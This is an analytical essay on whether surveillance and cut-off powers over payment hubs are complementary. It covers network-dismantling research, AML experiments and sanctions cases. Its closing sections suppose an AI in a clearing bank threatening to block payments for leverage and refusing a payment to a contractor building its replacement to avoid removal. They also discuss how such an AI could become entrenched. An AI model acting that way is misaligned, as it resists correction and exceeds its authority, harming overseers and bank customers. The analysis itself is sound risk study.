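Tether can trace a payment and also freeze it, but an authority with both powers doesn't necessarily gain anything extra from the combination. Economists call that extra gain complementarity: two powers held together yield more than the sum of what each yields alone. If V is the value of an outcome to the authority, surveillance and denial are complementary when

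V(both) + V(neither) > V(watch only) + V(cut only)

In other words, surveillance has to be worth more to an authority that can cut than to one that can't.

### Twenty fronts among a thousand firms

Suppose 1,000 firms use a hub and 20 of them are front companies, which together move $900 million a year in equal shares. An authority can cut off 20 firms. If it picks them blindly, it can expect to hit less than one front and stop 2 percent of the money on average. With public records of the kind C4ADS used for North Korea, it finds five fronts and stops 25 percent. With hub surveillance, it finds 16 and stops 80 percent. Without the power to cut firms off, it stops none of the money, whether or not it can watch the hub.

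With the percentages in the inequality, 80 + 0 is much more than 0 + 2. But no real authority picks targets at random, so public information is a fairer baseline than random choice. Hub surveillance still beats that baseline by 55 points, or $495 million a year.

This result partly follows from what V counts. If V is only the money stopped, watching alone has zero value by definition, and any surveillance that improves the choice of targets will pass the test. But if an authority that can only watch gives its 16 names to an ally, which cuts off 12 of them, watching alone yields 60. The right side of the inequality is then 60 + 25 = 85, which is more than 80, so the two powers are no longer complementary. The information is as useful as before, but the authority gets most of the benefit without having the power to cut.

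The lead over public information also changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Public information stops | Hub surveillance stops | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 percent | 80 percent | 55 points |
| Half of each blocked flow relocates | 12.5 percent | 40 percent | 27.5 points |
| The five publicly known fronts carry 60 percent of the money | 60 percent | 89 percent | 29 points |
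| Each surviving front can double its business | 0 percent | 60 percent | 60 points |
| A year later, half of the fronts avoid the hub | 25 percent | 40 percent | 15 points |

The third row matters because the biggest fronts may also leave the most traces in public records. Real flows can be very uneven. In FinCEN's Iranian data, 166 companies accounted for 95 percent of the recorded activity.

In the fourth row, the blocked money can only move to fronts that survive. Cutting five fronts leaves 15, which have room for all of the money, so the authority stops none of it. Cutting 16 leaves four, which can take on only $180 million of the $720 million. Relocation can therefore make surveillance more valuable if new fronts are hard to set up. In practice they seem easy to set up, so the second row is probably more realistic.

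The last row adds a second round. The owners replace every front they lost, and half of the 20 fronts get paid in dirhams or stablecoins, which the authority can't see through the hub. It therefore finds eight fronts instead of 16. Over the two years it still stops $1.08 billion, more than the $900 million it could stop if it spent the first year only watching and then cut off all 20. So in this example it's better to cut early, even though the authority can then see fewer of the fronts.

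If there is no limit on cuts, the authority can stop everything without surveillance by cutting off all 1,000 firms, but 980 of them are innocent. Surveillance then reduces the harm to innocent firms but doesn't make the cuts more effective. To match the 80 percent without surveillance, the authority would have to cut off about 800 firms at random, about 784 of them innocent.

Whether hub surveillance is better than cutting off everyone depends on how much the authority cares about innocent firms. Cutting off everyone stops $180 million more, or about $184,000 for each of 980 innocent firms. An authority that values the harm of wrongly excluding a firm at less than that would rather cut off everyone. FinCEN put no figure on the harm to honest customers in its notice on Banque Misr UAE, so it's hard to tell which option it would prefer.

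### Networks with hubs and without

The example treats each firm separately. In a network, cutting off one firm can also cut off others that depend on it, so choosing the right target might matter even more. Network scientists study this by removing nodes (the firms, people or computers in a network) and measuring how well the rest stay connected.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási ran the classic experiment in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They built two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, they placed the links at random, so most nodes had about the same number. In the other, which they called scale-free, each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produced a few large hubs and many nodes with few links.

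Removing 5 percent of the scale-free network's nodes at random did not change the average path length between the remaining nodes, but removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled it. In the network without hubs, removing the best-connected nodes instead of random ones made no substantial difference to path length.

They also measured when each network broke up. The network without hubs broke up after it lost about 28 percent of its nodes. The scale-free one broke up at about 18 percent under targeted removal, but under random removal it shrank slowly as single nodes dropped off. Real networks were more fragile. A 6,209-node map of the Internet broke up when they removed the best-connected 3 percent, fewer than 200 nodes. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up at 6.7 percent.

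So knowing whom to remove adds a lot if the network has hubs and rather little if it doesn't. But hubs are the nodes an outsider is most likely to know about already. Anyone in banking can name the New York banks that clear the most dollars. The experiment compares targeted removal with random removal, which is like comparing 80 percent with 2 percent in the worked example. It doesn't measure how much hub surveillance adds to public information.

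### Working from a bad map

A few studies come closer by giving the attacker a faulty copy of the network. In *The Impact of Imperfect Information on Network Attack*, Melchionna, Caloca and colleagues (2014) took networks of 2,500 nodes and gave the attacker a copy with some true links deleted and false ones added. The attacker chose targets from that copy, and the researchers removed the same nodes from the real network.

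In networks with hubs, errors in the map hardly mattered at first. Even when the map lacked 75 percent of the true links and contained as many false links as the real network had true ones, the attacker could halve the largest connected group almost as quickly as with a perfect map. The hubs had so many links that they still stood out. Errors mattered more in networks without hubs, where missing links did much more damage than the same number of false ones.

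An attacker may not need a full map of the network. In *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks*, Xiao and Xiao found that attacks can be highly efficient even when they use only local information to spread from a node to its neighbours. An investigator does something similar by starting with one known front company and looking at whom it pays.

These results are encouraging for a government with incomplete records, but Melchionna and colleagues chose the missing links at random, whereas owners of front companies try to hide the important ones.

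They also left every person on the map. *Garbage in Garbage out* (Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte, 2025) removed people from the maps of four real networks with between 17 and 139 members: a New York cocaine ring, a London gang, the Madrid train bombers and part of the 'Ndrangheta mafia. It tested nine ways of choosing targets, running each 1,000 times at every level of missing data.

They concluded that leaving out 20 percent of the data could severely impair the leading methods. They scored each attack by how much of the network stayed connected, on average, over the series of removals. For the 'Ndrangheta network, the average score with a full map was 0.33, and their estimates imply that hiding a fifth of the members would raise it by about 0.14. Wrong links on the map weakened the attacks much less, unless a large share of the members had several each.

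Hub surveillance in the worked example also misses a fifth of the fronts, but it loses only a fifth of the effect because no front depends on another. In a real network, the people missing from the map may be the ones who connect the others, so missing them could reduce the effect by more than their share of the network.

Yeung and colleagues also tested a way for leaders to hide. The leader drops a tie to a well-connected associate, who then forms ties to less connected members. After eight rounds, the cocaine ring was much harder to break up. The 'Ndrangheta network gained little because it was already decentralised.

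A real police operation provides some evidence too. Between 2014 and 2016, Brazil's federal police raided a child abuse ring on the dark web. da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, calculated that the police would have had to target about 60 percent of the core users to break the network's connections completely. The actual arrests damaged the network about as much as removing users at random would have. So investigators don't automatically find the nodes that an algorithm would choose. This doesn't mean the operation failed, because the police presumably wanted to catch offenders whether or not the forum stayed connected.

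### Teaching a program whom to remove

Finding the smallest set of nodes that breaks up a large network is too hard to do exactly, so researchers use shortcuts. The simplest is to remove the node with the most links, recount the links and repeat. Since about 2020, researchers have also trained neural networks to choose which nodes to remove.

The best known of these programs is FINDER, from Fan, Zeng and colleagues, in *Finding key players in complex networks through deep reinforcement learning* (2020). It learns by playing a removal game on artificial networks of 30 to 50 nodes:

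1. The program removes a node, and its reward is larger the more the network's connectedness drops.
2. At first it picks nodes at random. As training goes on, it relies more on what has worked before, until only 5 percent of its picks are random.
3. A neural network turns each node's position, including its neighbours and their neighbours, into a list of numbers. From these it estimates the total reward that would follow from removing the node.
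4. On a real network, FINDER removes the nodes with the highest estimates, usually in batches.

Fan and colleagues reported that FINDER clearly beat hand-written rules on speed and the quality of its choices. According to a later count, they compared 11 methods on nine networks.

FINDER still uses some network features that its designers chose in advance. In *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025), Tian, Ferraro and colleagues built MIND, a program that uses only the links. They trained it on 10,000 artificial networks over eight million games, then tested it against eight other methods on real networks of 128 to 1.4 million nodes. With MIND's score for remaining connectedness set at 100 (lower is better), a rival learned method called GDM scored 104, and the best hand-designed method, Explosive Immunization, scored 108. On technological networks, including power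 grids and roads, MIND did slightly worse than two of the hand-designed methods.

These margins are small, and a larger comparison doesn't confirm them. In *NetBreaker*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) ran 30 methods, 12 of them learned, on 185 networks. They counted how many nodes each method had to remove before the largest connected group had at most a tenth of the original nodes.

| Method | How it chooses | Median share of nodes removed | Networks completed |
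|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No information | 77.3 percent | 100 percent |
| Static degree | Most links on the original map | 20.0 percent | 100 percent |
| Adaptive degree | Most links, counted again after each removal | 16.1 percent | 100 percent |
| FINDER | Learned | 15.3 percent | 100 percent |
| MIND | Learned | 14.7 percent | 85.4 percent |
| Stable-AGDM+R | Learned, then puts back nodes it didn't need to remove | 11.4 percent | 90.8 percent |
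| CoreHD | Most links within the network's core, then puts back nodes it didn't need to remove | 10.7 percent | 100 percent |

CoreHD, a simple rule, typically took less than two seconds. The medians cover only the networks that each method completed, so they may make the learned methods that failed on some of the larger networks look better than they are. Yang and colleagues concluded that learned methods don't consistently beat strong hand-designed ones.

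The table also shows roughly how much different kinds of knowledge help the attacker. Knowing how many links each node has lowers the share of nodes that the attacker must remove from 77 to 20 percent. The best algorithm in the table, using the same map, lowers it by only another 9 percentage points. Most of the gain therefore comes from knowing roughly who is well connected. An authority without access to the hub might get some of this knowledge from public information, such as which firms trade the most.

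A better algorithm also doesn't make up for a bad map of the network. All 30 methods worked from complete maps. When Yeung and colleagues hid members of the more resilient criminal networks, FINDER, which had done well with full information, became much less effective. *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* (2026) points out that a learned method's performance also depends on how closely the real network resembles its training networks, and that the method offers no way to check this in advance. Officials may not know the true shape of a hidden payment network even afterwards.

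### When the network grows back

In the experiments described so far, nobody reacts to the removals. Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014), summarised in Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), let the network recover. They combined Dutch police intelligence from 2008 to 2012 with arrest records to map the people who grew cannabis illegally in one region. They then simulated five strategies for removing people from the network. Two targeted people in powerful positions, two targeted people with valuable skills or roles, and one picked people at random. They used three rules for how the network repaired the gaps.

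None of the five strategies worked, and some made the network more efficient. Public Safety Canada suggests that the original network was inefficient because nothing had forced it to improve. The study found that police have a better chance against a recently formed network. It also suggested that continued pressure could help, because such pressure should gradually make a network more visible.

van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, came to nearly the opposite view on visibility. They used Dutch police data on 295 people with 603 connections between them. In their model, each person decides whether to commit crimes and whom to work with. People gain when they have partners with complementary roles, such as a financier and a transporter, but each potential partnership also makes them easier to notice. The researchers adjusted the model until it produced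 networks like the real one, then simulated arrests, recruited informants and reintegrated offenders into society.

Some interventions left a network with fewer connections but more crime. Arresting the people who linked otherwise separate groups was among the most effective strategies, but its effect faded. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) describes the danger of a network becoming harder to monitor just when enforcement pressure is highest. This resembles the last row of the first table, where the authority's cuts drive half the fronts away from the hub.

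I would be careful with this result because "visibility" in the model means the number of connections, which isn't the same as what the police can see. The researchers also recorded the largest swing after each intervention instead of the average, so brief surges in crime have a large effect on the results.

The results of the two Dutch studies may differ because of how people recover. Someone who needs a new partner has to look for one, which is risky and can attract attention. In the model by van Elteren and colleagues, people can also drop partners and lie low. Both responses occur in payments. Huione's customers moved openly to a competitor, whereas much of Iran's dollar business went into front companies.

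Targeting can keep its advantage even when a network adapts. In *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017), Bright and colleagues compared five targeting strategies with random removal, with and without adaptation. Removing the people who lie on the most paths between others disrupted the network in the fewest steps, ahead of strategies aimed at people who held money or chemicals for making drugs.

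Speed is important too. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of Brazilian police intelligence, argues that police can treat a network as fixed if they strike again before it can recover. Financial measures are slow by that standard. Huione's marketplace business seems to have recovered months before FinCEN's ban was final.

### Why payments are different

No public experiment of this kind seems to have used a payment hub's records. In *Weak Links in Finance and Supply Chains are Easily Weaponized* (2022), Farrell and Newman called data on financial networks patchy and urged researchers to map the networks and use algorithms to find the bottlenecks.

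The closest study, *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020), instead based its simulation on 16,847 real drug deals between 7,295 users of a darknet market. Removing the most important users worked well on a large scale. But when the attack reached only a small part of the network, two cruder methods deterred more buyers and deals: removing many users with few connections, and flooding the market with misleading signals. If a cutoff works mainly through fear, as it did with Banco Delta Asia, precise knowledge of the network matters less.

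In most of the other experiments, the attacker wants to break the network into pieces, while the Treasury wants payments to keep working for everyone except the parties it has excluded. If officials ran CoreHD on a map of dollar payments, it would probably first remove the big New York banks, which are the hubs that let the United States watch payments and cut parties off.

Many of the experiments also treat all links as equal, so a grocery wholesaler with 500 small customers looks more important than a front company that makes two payments of $50 million. Links are a poor guide to whether money can move, because two companies that have never dealt with each other can do so tomorrow if both have bank accounts. Most of these simulations also add no new participants, whereas an owner who loses a front company can register a new one.

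*Deep-learning-aided dismantling of interdependent networks* (2026) addresses some of these problems. It covers networks that depend on each other, as trade and payments do, and allows removal costs to differ between nodes. But it sets those costs at random or by the number of links. For sanctions, the most important removal cost is the harm to people who did nothing wrong, which may have little to do with how many links a firm has.

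The United States ran into this problem in 2018, when it sanctioned the Russian oligarch Oleg Deripaska and his companies, including the aluminium producer Rusal, without working out who depended on Rusal's metal. According to Farrell and Newman, it soon became clear that the measure might devastate European carmakers, and Washington in effect wound down some of the sanctions after requiring the companies to reduce Deripaska's stake.

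## Would an AI that can watch and cut gain far more than one that can do only one?

The US government could probably have found out who bought Rusal's aluminium before it sanctioned the company in 2018. It had the power both to ask for that information and to impose sanctions, but nobody brought the information to the sanctions decision in time. In payments, a chain of people has to turn transaction data into a decision to cut someone off, from the clerk who files a suspicious activity report to the lawyer who checks the finished case. An AI inside a payment hub could in principle do all of their work.

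### Three systems in one bank

Suppose a New York clearing bank installs one of three AI systems. The first can read every payment message but can't stop payments, so it sends the names of suspected front companies to officials. The second can refuse payments but can't read the bank's records, so it refuses payments involving whichever companies officials name. The third can read the messages and refuse payments on its own judgment.

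Suppose that without any of these systems, officials need 300 days to recognise a new front company and another 300 to cut it off. The owner then needs 30 days to set up a replacement, and the cycle starts again. The money moves for 600 days out of every 630, so officials stop about 5 percent of it. In general, if a front lasts D days and replacing it takes R days, the share stopped is R / (D + R).

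The read-only system recognises a front in three days, but officials still take 300 days to act. The refuse-only system acts as soon as it has a name, but it has to wait 300 days to get one.

| System | Days until the front is cut off | Money stopped if replacement takes 30 days | Money stopped if it takes one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 5 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Reads only | 303 | 9 percent | 0.3 percent |
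| Refuses only | 300 | 9 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Does both | 3 | 91 percent | 25 percent |

The ability to watch transactions or to cut off access barely helps an AI on its own, because each removes only one of two long waits. Having both abilities removes both waits, and the gain is much larger than the two separate gains combined (91 + 5 is far more than 9 + 9).

But this gain depends on officials being slow. If they could act on a name within five days, the read-only system would stop 79 percent of the money, and combining the powers would add 12 percentage points instead of 78. Most of the benefit comes from removing the delay, which can also be done without giving one AI both powers.

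The AI does worse in the last column. If the owner can replace a front in a day, even the system with both powers lets three quarters of the money through, and an owner who keeps spare companies ready loses nothing.

Recent writing on AI and power comes close to predicting a large gain from combining watching and cutting. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI sharply reduces the labour needed for mass surveillance, which is then used for predictive policing. Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026), in *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders*, argue that anything that becomes visible in financial data can be governed, wherever it is. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, applies both of Farrell and Newman's hub effects to the AI industry.

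In these arguments, though, governments, regulators or banks hold the power, and AI is either their tool or the thing they control. The claim that an AI with both powers would gain far more than an AI with only one is inferred from the network theory and seems not to have been tested directly. The evidence on how much AI improves surveillance is much better.

### Aurora: from one bank's view to many countries'

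Some of the most useful experiments come from the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks (and unrelated to the Commerce Department's BIS). The Hub's researchers tested how many more money launderers a computer could find with payment data from several banks instead of one.

BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2* used invented data, because in real data nobody knows who all the launderers are. The data set covers more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. In a typical scheme, money starts in one account, spreads through several layers of other accounts and comes back together at the end. At each layer, the people who lend their accounts keep a little as pay. Other schemes keep every payment below the reporting limit.

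The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) compared three views of these payments: one bank's own records, all payments in one country, and all payments across borders. Fixed rules of the kind banks commonly use caught at most 25 percent of the launderers when each bank worked alone. Machine learning caught more than twice as many from the same records. A graph neural network, which learns from the pattern of who pays whom, caught about 80 percent with the cross-border view.

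So very roughly half of the improvement came from a better method and half from a wider view. Compared with a single bank's rules, most of the trained models also produced about 40 percent fewer false alarms with one bank's records and about 75 percent fewer with a national view. Simpler models gained little from the wider view because they weren't built to use the network.

The project also tested whether someone could get the wide view without collecting everyone's raw records. With encryption and added noise protecting the data, the best model still caught about 75 percent of launderers across borders. When banks kept their records and shared only what their models had learned, the figure was slightly below 70 percent, and the reduction in false alarms fell to 40 percent. This matters for the joint gain because it suggests that banks could get much of a hub's view by pooling information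 among themselves.

Aurora probably makes the computer look better than it would be in practice. Its launderers finished every scheme within 14 days and never changed their methods in response to the model, whereas the owner of a real front company would learn which payments failed and try something else. Every record was also complete and in the same format.

### Hertha: a smaller gain against better banks

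A second project, Hertha, tested the banks more fairly. The Innovation Hub ran it with the Bank of England and published the results in June 2025. The researchers simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. About 1 percent of the accounts were illicit.

Each of the eight simulated banks could see everything about its own customers, including their cash deposits. The payment system had data on payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and a coded identifier for each account. In the collaborative version, the banks added the payment system's risk scores to their own models. BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* reports the share of illicit accounts that each approach found when it flagged the riskiest 1 percent of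 accounts.

| Laundering schemes | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types in the training data | 52 percent | 48 percent | 57 percent |
| New types | 33 percent | 31 percent | 41 percent |
| All | 44 percent | 39 percent | 49 percent |

The hub found fewer illicit accounts than the banks did. Its view improved results by five percentage points for banks that already had a good model, and by eight points for new types of scheme. It doubled accuracy for some complicated schemes spread over many banks, but helped little against schemes that involved few accounts or a lot of cash.

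Aurora's headline figures look much better than Hertha's partly because they compare a good model using all the data with simple rules using one bank's data. Hertha is the better guide to how much a hub's data adds once banks have good models too. A New York correspondent bank falls between a hub and a single bank, since it sees names and stated purposes but knows little about the companies behind them. Neither project closely matches sanctions work, and Hertha left out business accounts.

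A newer type of model made the hub's view more valuable, raising the payment system's score on new schemes from 0.10 to 0.23, where 1 is perfect. With the same type of model, adding the banks' knowledge of their customers raised the score only to 0.24. All of these scores are still low, since people in the industry whom the project consulted consider anything above 0.30 high.

The false alarms matter most for an AI that can refuse payments. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5 percent of the flags were wrong. When it flagged 10,000, it found 51 percent of the illicit accounts, but 73 percent of the flags were wrong. An AI that cut off every account on the longer list would stop about 2,700 launderers and 7,300 innocent customers. If it used the shorter list, it would cut off only 25 innocent customers but miss about 91 percent of the illicit accounts.

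Both projects also found that models do much better when they can learn from labelled cases. In Hertha, models without labels found 6 percent of illicit accounts, compared with 39 percent for models with them. An AI alone in a hub would therefore still need someone outside to tell it which of its suspicions were right.

Nobody cut off an account in either experiment. Hertha's designers deliberately left that decision with the banks and so tested a read-only system that passes on warnings.

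### What banks and the Treasury already use

Language models can help with the narrower job of checking whether a name on a payment belongs to someone on a sanctions list. Banks usually do this with fuzzy matching, which looks for similar spellings and flags many innocent people. KPMG's *Financial Crime Fall 2025* (2025) describes research by the Federal Reserve Board in which language models reduced false alarms by 92 percent and improved detection by 11 percent, though they ran more slowly. Fewer false alarms would spare many customers a delayed payment. But better name matching wouldn't find a new front company, because its name isn't on a list yet.

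Banks have begun to use AI for the earlier steps too. The Treasury told Congress in March 2026 that firms were already using it to monitor transactions and draft suspicious activity reports, according to FindKnowDo's *Treasury Reports on Illicit Finance Risk in Digital Asset Sector*. RegTech Analyst's *How FinCEN's proposed rules are pushing AI in financial crime* describes FinCEN's April 2026 proposal as a sign that regulators may soon expect banks to use AI, but the article relays the views of WorkFusion, a company with an interest in that conclusion.

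The documents describe the government's use of AI more clearly for watching transactions than for cutting people off. The *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) includes finding money laundering and sanctions evasion in transaction data among the department's current and planned uses of AI. It doesn't connect any particular sanctions listing to an AI.

OFAC's main computer system handles a case from the first evidence through legal review to publication on the sanctions list. In US Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment* (2026), officials had to tick a box if any part of the system used AI, and they ticked "None of the above". That answer covers only this system, so OFAC's investigators could be using AI elsewhere.

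The gap may not last. The US Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* says that OFAC imposes more than ten times as many new sanctions a year as it did in 2001, and that its case management software "can no longer keep pace". OFAC began building a replacement, called STARS, in April 2025. The Treasury wants another $3.7 million a year for it and promises "AI-enabled workflows" and faster, more accurate targeting. "Workflows" could mean anything from sorting documents to suggesting whom to sanction, but officials would still make the decision.

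### Why the gain could be large

FinCEN mostly starts from payments that banks have reported, whereas an AI in the hub could examine every payment. It wouldn't need the $500,000 minimum that FinCEN used in its Iranian study, or depend on a bank like Bank of America to file its reports on time.

Asking people to report more isn't a good substitute. PYMNTS reports that Treasury officials think banks' habit of reporting every borderline case has "flooded the system with noise". A read-only AI would help with this problem as much as one that could also cut off access, so reading more widely improves surveillance without necessarily making the two powers more complementary. But an AI that finds more front companies also loses more by waiting for someone else to act.

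The strongest evidence that an AI would gain more from having both powers is how long people take to act. OFAC designated Naba Alzaki, one of the suspected front companies at Banque Misr UAE, a year after its money had moved through the bank. A system that could only recognise the company would have added it to OFAC's queue, but one that could also refuse its payments might have stopped most of that money if it had recognised the company in its first weeks.

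An AI with both powers could also learn from its own refusals. Suppose it refuses a $3.2 million payment from a Hong Kong company to a turbine supplier, and two days later a company it had not flagged sends the same supplier $3.2 million. The match is good evidence that the two companies have the same owner. A read-only system would never have seen the second payment, because the owner would have had no need to make it. A system that could only refuse payments wouldn't have detected the match.

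Learning from the results of each cut-off is probably the best reason for one system to hold both powers, since a quick handover between two separate systems wouldn't work quite as well. Human agencies learn in the same way, but slowly. FinCEN proposed to extend its ban to Huione's successors only after much of the business had moved. Officials are also slow to take names off their lists, while an AI could review its refusals every day. In a recent clean-up, officials removed or updated over 1,100 listings, according to US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Fourth Round of Sanctions Modernization Actions*.

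Finally, an AI that just refuses payments wouldn't have to publish its evidence. FinCEN's proposals give front companies months to move their money, and FBME kept the agency in court for 20 months. If a payment fails, the sender may not know whether the AI suspects anything or somebody mistyped an account number.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for whoever is cutting others off. The Treasury publicised its case against Banco Delta Asia to frighten other banks, and a secret refusal wouldn't have that effect. Secrecy also hides mistakes. Pavlidis and colleagues point out that people can challenge a suspicion more easily if they can trace it to a particular decision, and that tracing it is hard when a model builds the suspicion from scattered data. Rules against tipping off customers make mistakes even harder to challenge, so an AI could repeat the same one for years.

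### Why it could be much smaller

The AI in the New York bank has no authority of its own. The bank gives it access to the payment software, and the bank, a regulator or a court can take that access away. The AI lacks the jurisdiction and institutions that *Weaponized Interdependence* treats as necessary, so it can cut anyone off only while someone who has them agrees or fails to notice. Removing the legal delays would also require changing the law, because FinCEN spends part of the five months it takes to make a rule collecting public comments.

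Cutting also provokes responses that watching doesn't. Ruggi (2024) sorts states' responses to this kind of coercion into four types. States can move to another network or damage the one used against them, and both make sense whether they are being watched or have been cut off. They can also retaliate, which they mostly do after being cut off, or try to regain access through smuggling or concessions, which makes sense only after being cut off. A read-only AI may provoke no response if nobody knows about it, but once an AI starts refusing payments, its targets know that something in the hub has identified them.

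The targets can then use another bank or currency, as they have in most of the earlier cases, and the AI can no longer see the payments that leave. A front company only needs one bank that doesn't use the AI. Replacing SWIFT is harder, and Ruggi notes that China's and Russia's alternatives to it have struggled to gain ground.

Mistakes would also create opponents faster than they do now. A company wrongly cut off by a human agency may complain for years with little effect, but if an AI wrongly refuses 7,300 customers in an afternoon, they will fill the bank's telephone lines by evening, and some will have political connections. The bank could tell the AI to refuse only the clearest cases, but then it would miss most of the fronts, as Hertha's shorter list did. It could also hold doubtful payments for a day and ask for invoices, which would reduce the harm but bring back some of the delay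 that the AI was meant to avoid.

A refuse-only system may have better information than the worked example assumes. Outsiders can already supply the names of targets, as Tether's freezes and C4ADS's work on North Korea showed. Aurora's banks also learned from each other without handing over their records. If good names arrive quickly, being able to read the hub's data adds less.

Each power is also useful alone, which the example doesn't show because it counts only the money stopped. An AI that could only read a large clearing bank's payments might notice that an oil trader was running out of dollars and would soon accept a lower price. It might also predict an invasion from a rush of orders for medical supplies. An AI that could only block payments could threaten to stop everyone's until it got what it wanted, with little need to know who was making them.

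Suppose that reading transactions is worth 60 to whoever controls the AI, threatening to cut people off is worth 50, and doing both is worth 120. The controller is very powerful, but only 10 of the 120 comes from combining the two abilities, so splitting the AI into two systems would do little to reassure someone who worried about it.

### When the joint gain is large, modest or negative

Combining watching with cutting adds the most when the hub is hard to leave, front companies take a long time to replace, and officials are slow to act. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) argues that a conduit's controller has a chokepoint if the conduit is the only source of something vital, but not if there are several. For technology, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that this power depends on market share, but also on how much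 stock buyers have, what switching costs, and how long a new supplier needs to qualify or build a factory.

By those standards, some technology hubs would suit such an AI better than a payment hub. Companies increasingly rent AI models that run on a supplier's computers, so the supplier can see how they use the models and can refuse to serve them. *Digital Disintegration* calls the few firms that set the terms of access to advanced AI "digital warlords". *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that when export controls hit certain frontier models, businesses lost access at the same time on all the big cloud platforms, because the duty to comply fell on the model's supplier.

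A supplier that used an AI to decide whom to refuse could therefore both watch its customers and cut them off without asking a bank or a court. Customers might find it harder to replace the supplier than a front company would to replace its bank. But many could switch to a somewhat worse model that they can download and run themselves, and the supplier could then no longer monitor their use.

The gain from having both abilities is modest if an AI that can only watch can pass its warnings to someone who acts within days, or if an AI that can only cut can learn from outsiders whom to cut off. It is also modest, as the table shows, when owners can replace a front company in a day. Ordinary shell companies are closer to this case. Opening a bank account for a shell company can take longer than registering it, so an AI might usefully make bank accounts harder to get.

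The gain from combining the two powers can even be negative. Suppose that when different parties hold them, reading a hub's payments is worth 60 and threatening to refuse them is worth 20. One AI then takes over both. Its better targeting adds 20, but its users find out and half of the payments move elsewhere, which reduces the value of reading to 30 and of the threat to 10. Together the powers are now worth 60, which is less than the 80 they were worth separately and the same as the controller would have had from reading alone.

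Whether an AI would gain far more from being able to both watch and cut depends on how users react. Most banks would put up with an AI that stopped only obvious criminals. They would be much less willing to keep using it if they thought it also used what it read to target its owner's competitors.

### A large gain without a decisive advantage

Even an AI that stopped 91 percent of a country's hidden payments would not necessarily have a decisive advantage over all its rivals, though it would have a large gain over systems with only one power. A decisive advantage would require that nobody could recover by moving to another hub, striking back or switching the AI off. The United States has been able to both watch and cut off dollar payments for decades, yet North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and Iran has kept selling oil for most of the time since. An AI would act faster than the Treasury,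 but it couldn't block cash carried by hand or coal transferred from ship to ship.

AI risk researchers disagree about how permanent this kind of power would be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that power concentrated through AI infrastructure "will be nearly impossible to reverse once established". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, in effect, that concentration alone isn't enough to show that people would be permanently disempowered. Anyone who predicts that outcome also has to explain why the usual ways of correcting the problem would fail.

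That explanation is hard to give for an AI in a single hub. Most plausibly, the AI would use both powers against the people trying to remove it. It might see the bank pay a deposit to a contractor for a replacement system, work out what the deposit was for, and refuse the next payment. But the contractor would ask where the money was, and the bank could pay through a competitor or disconnect the software.

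The explanation becomes more believable if the same AI runs most of the large hubs and the banks no longer have staff who can process payments without it. A bank would then have no competitor to turn to, and disconnecting the software would stop everyone's wages. Some of that dependence could develop without hostile action by the AI, because each bank would save money by laying off those staff.
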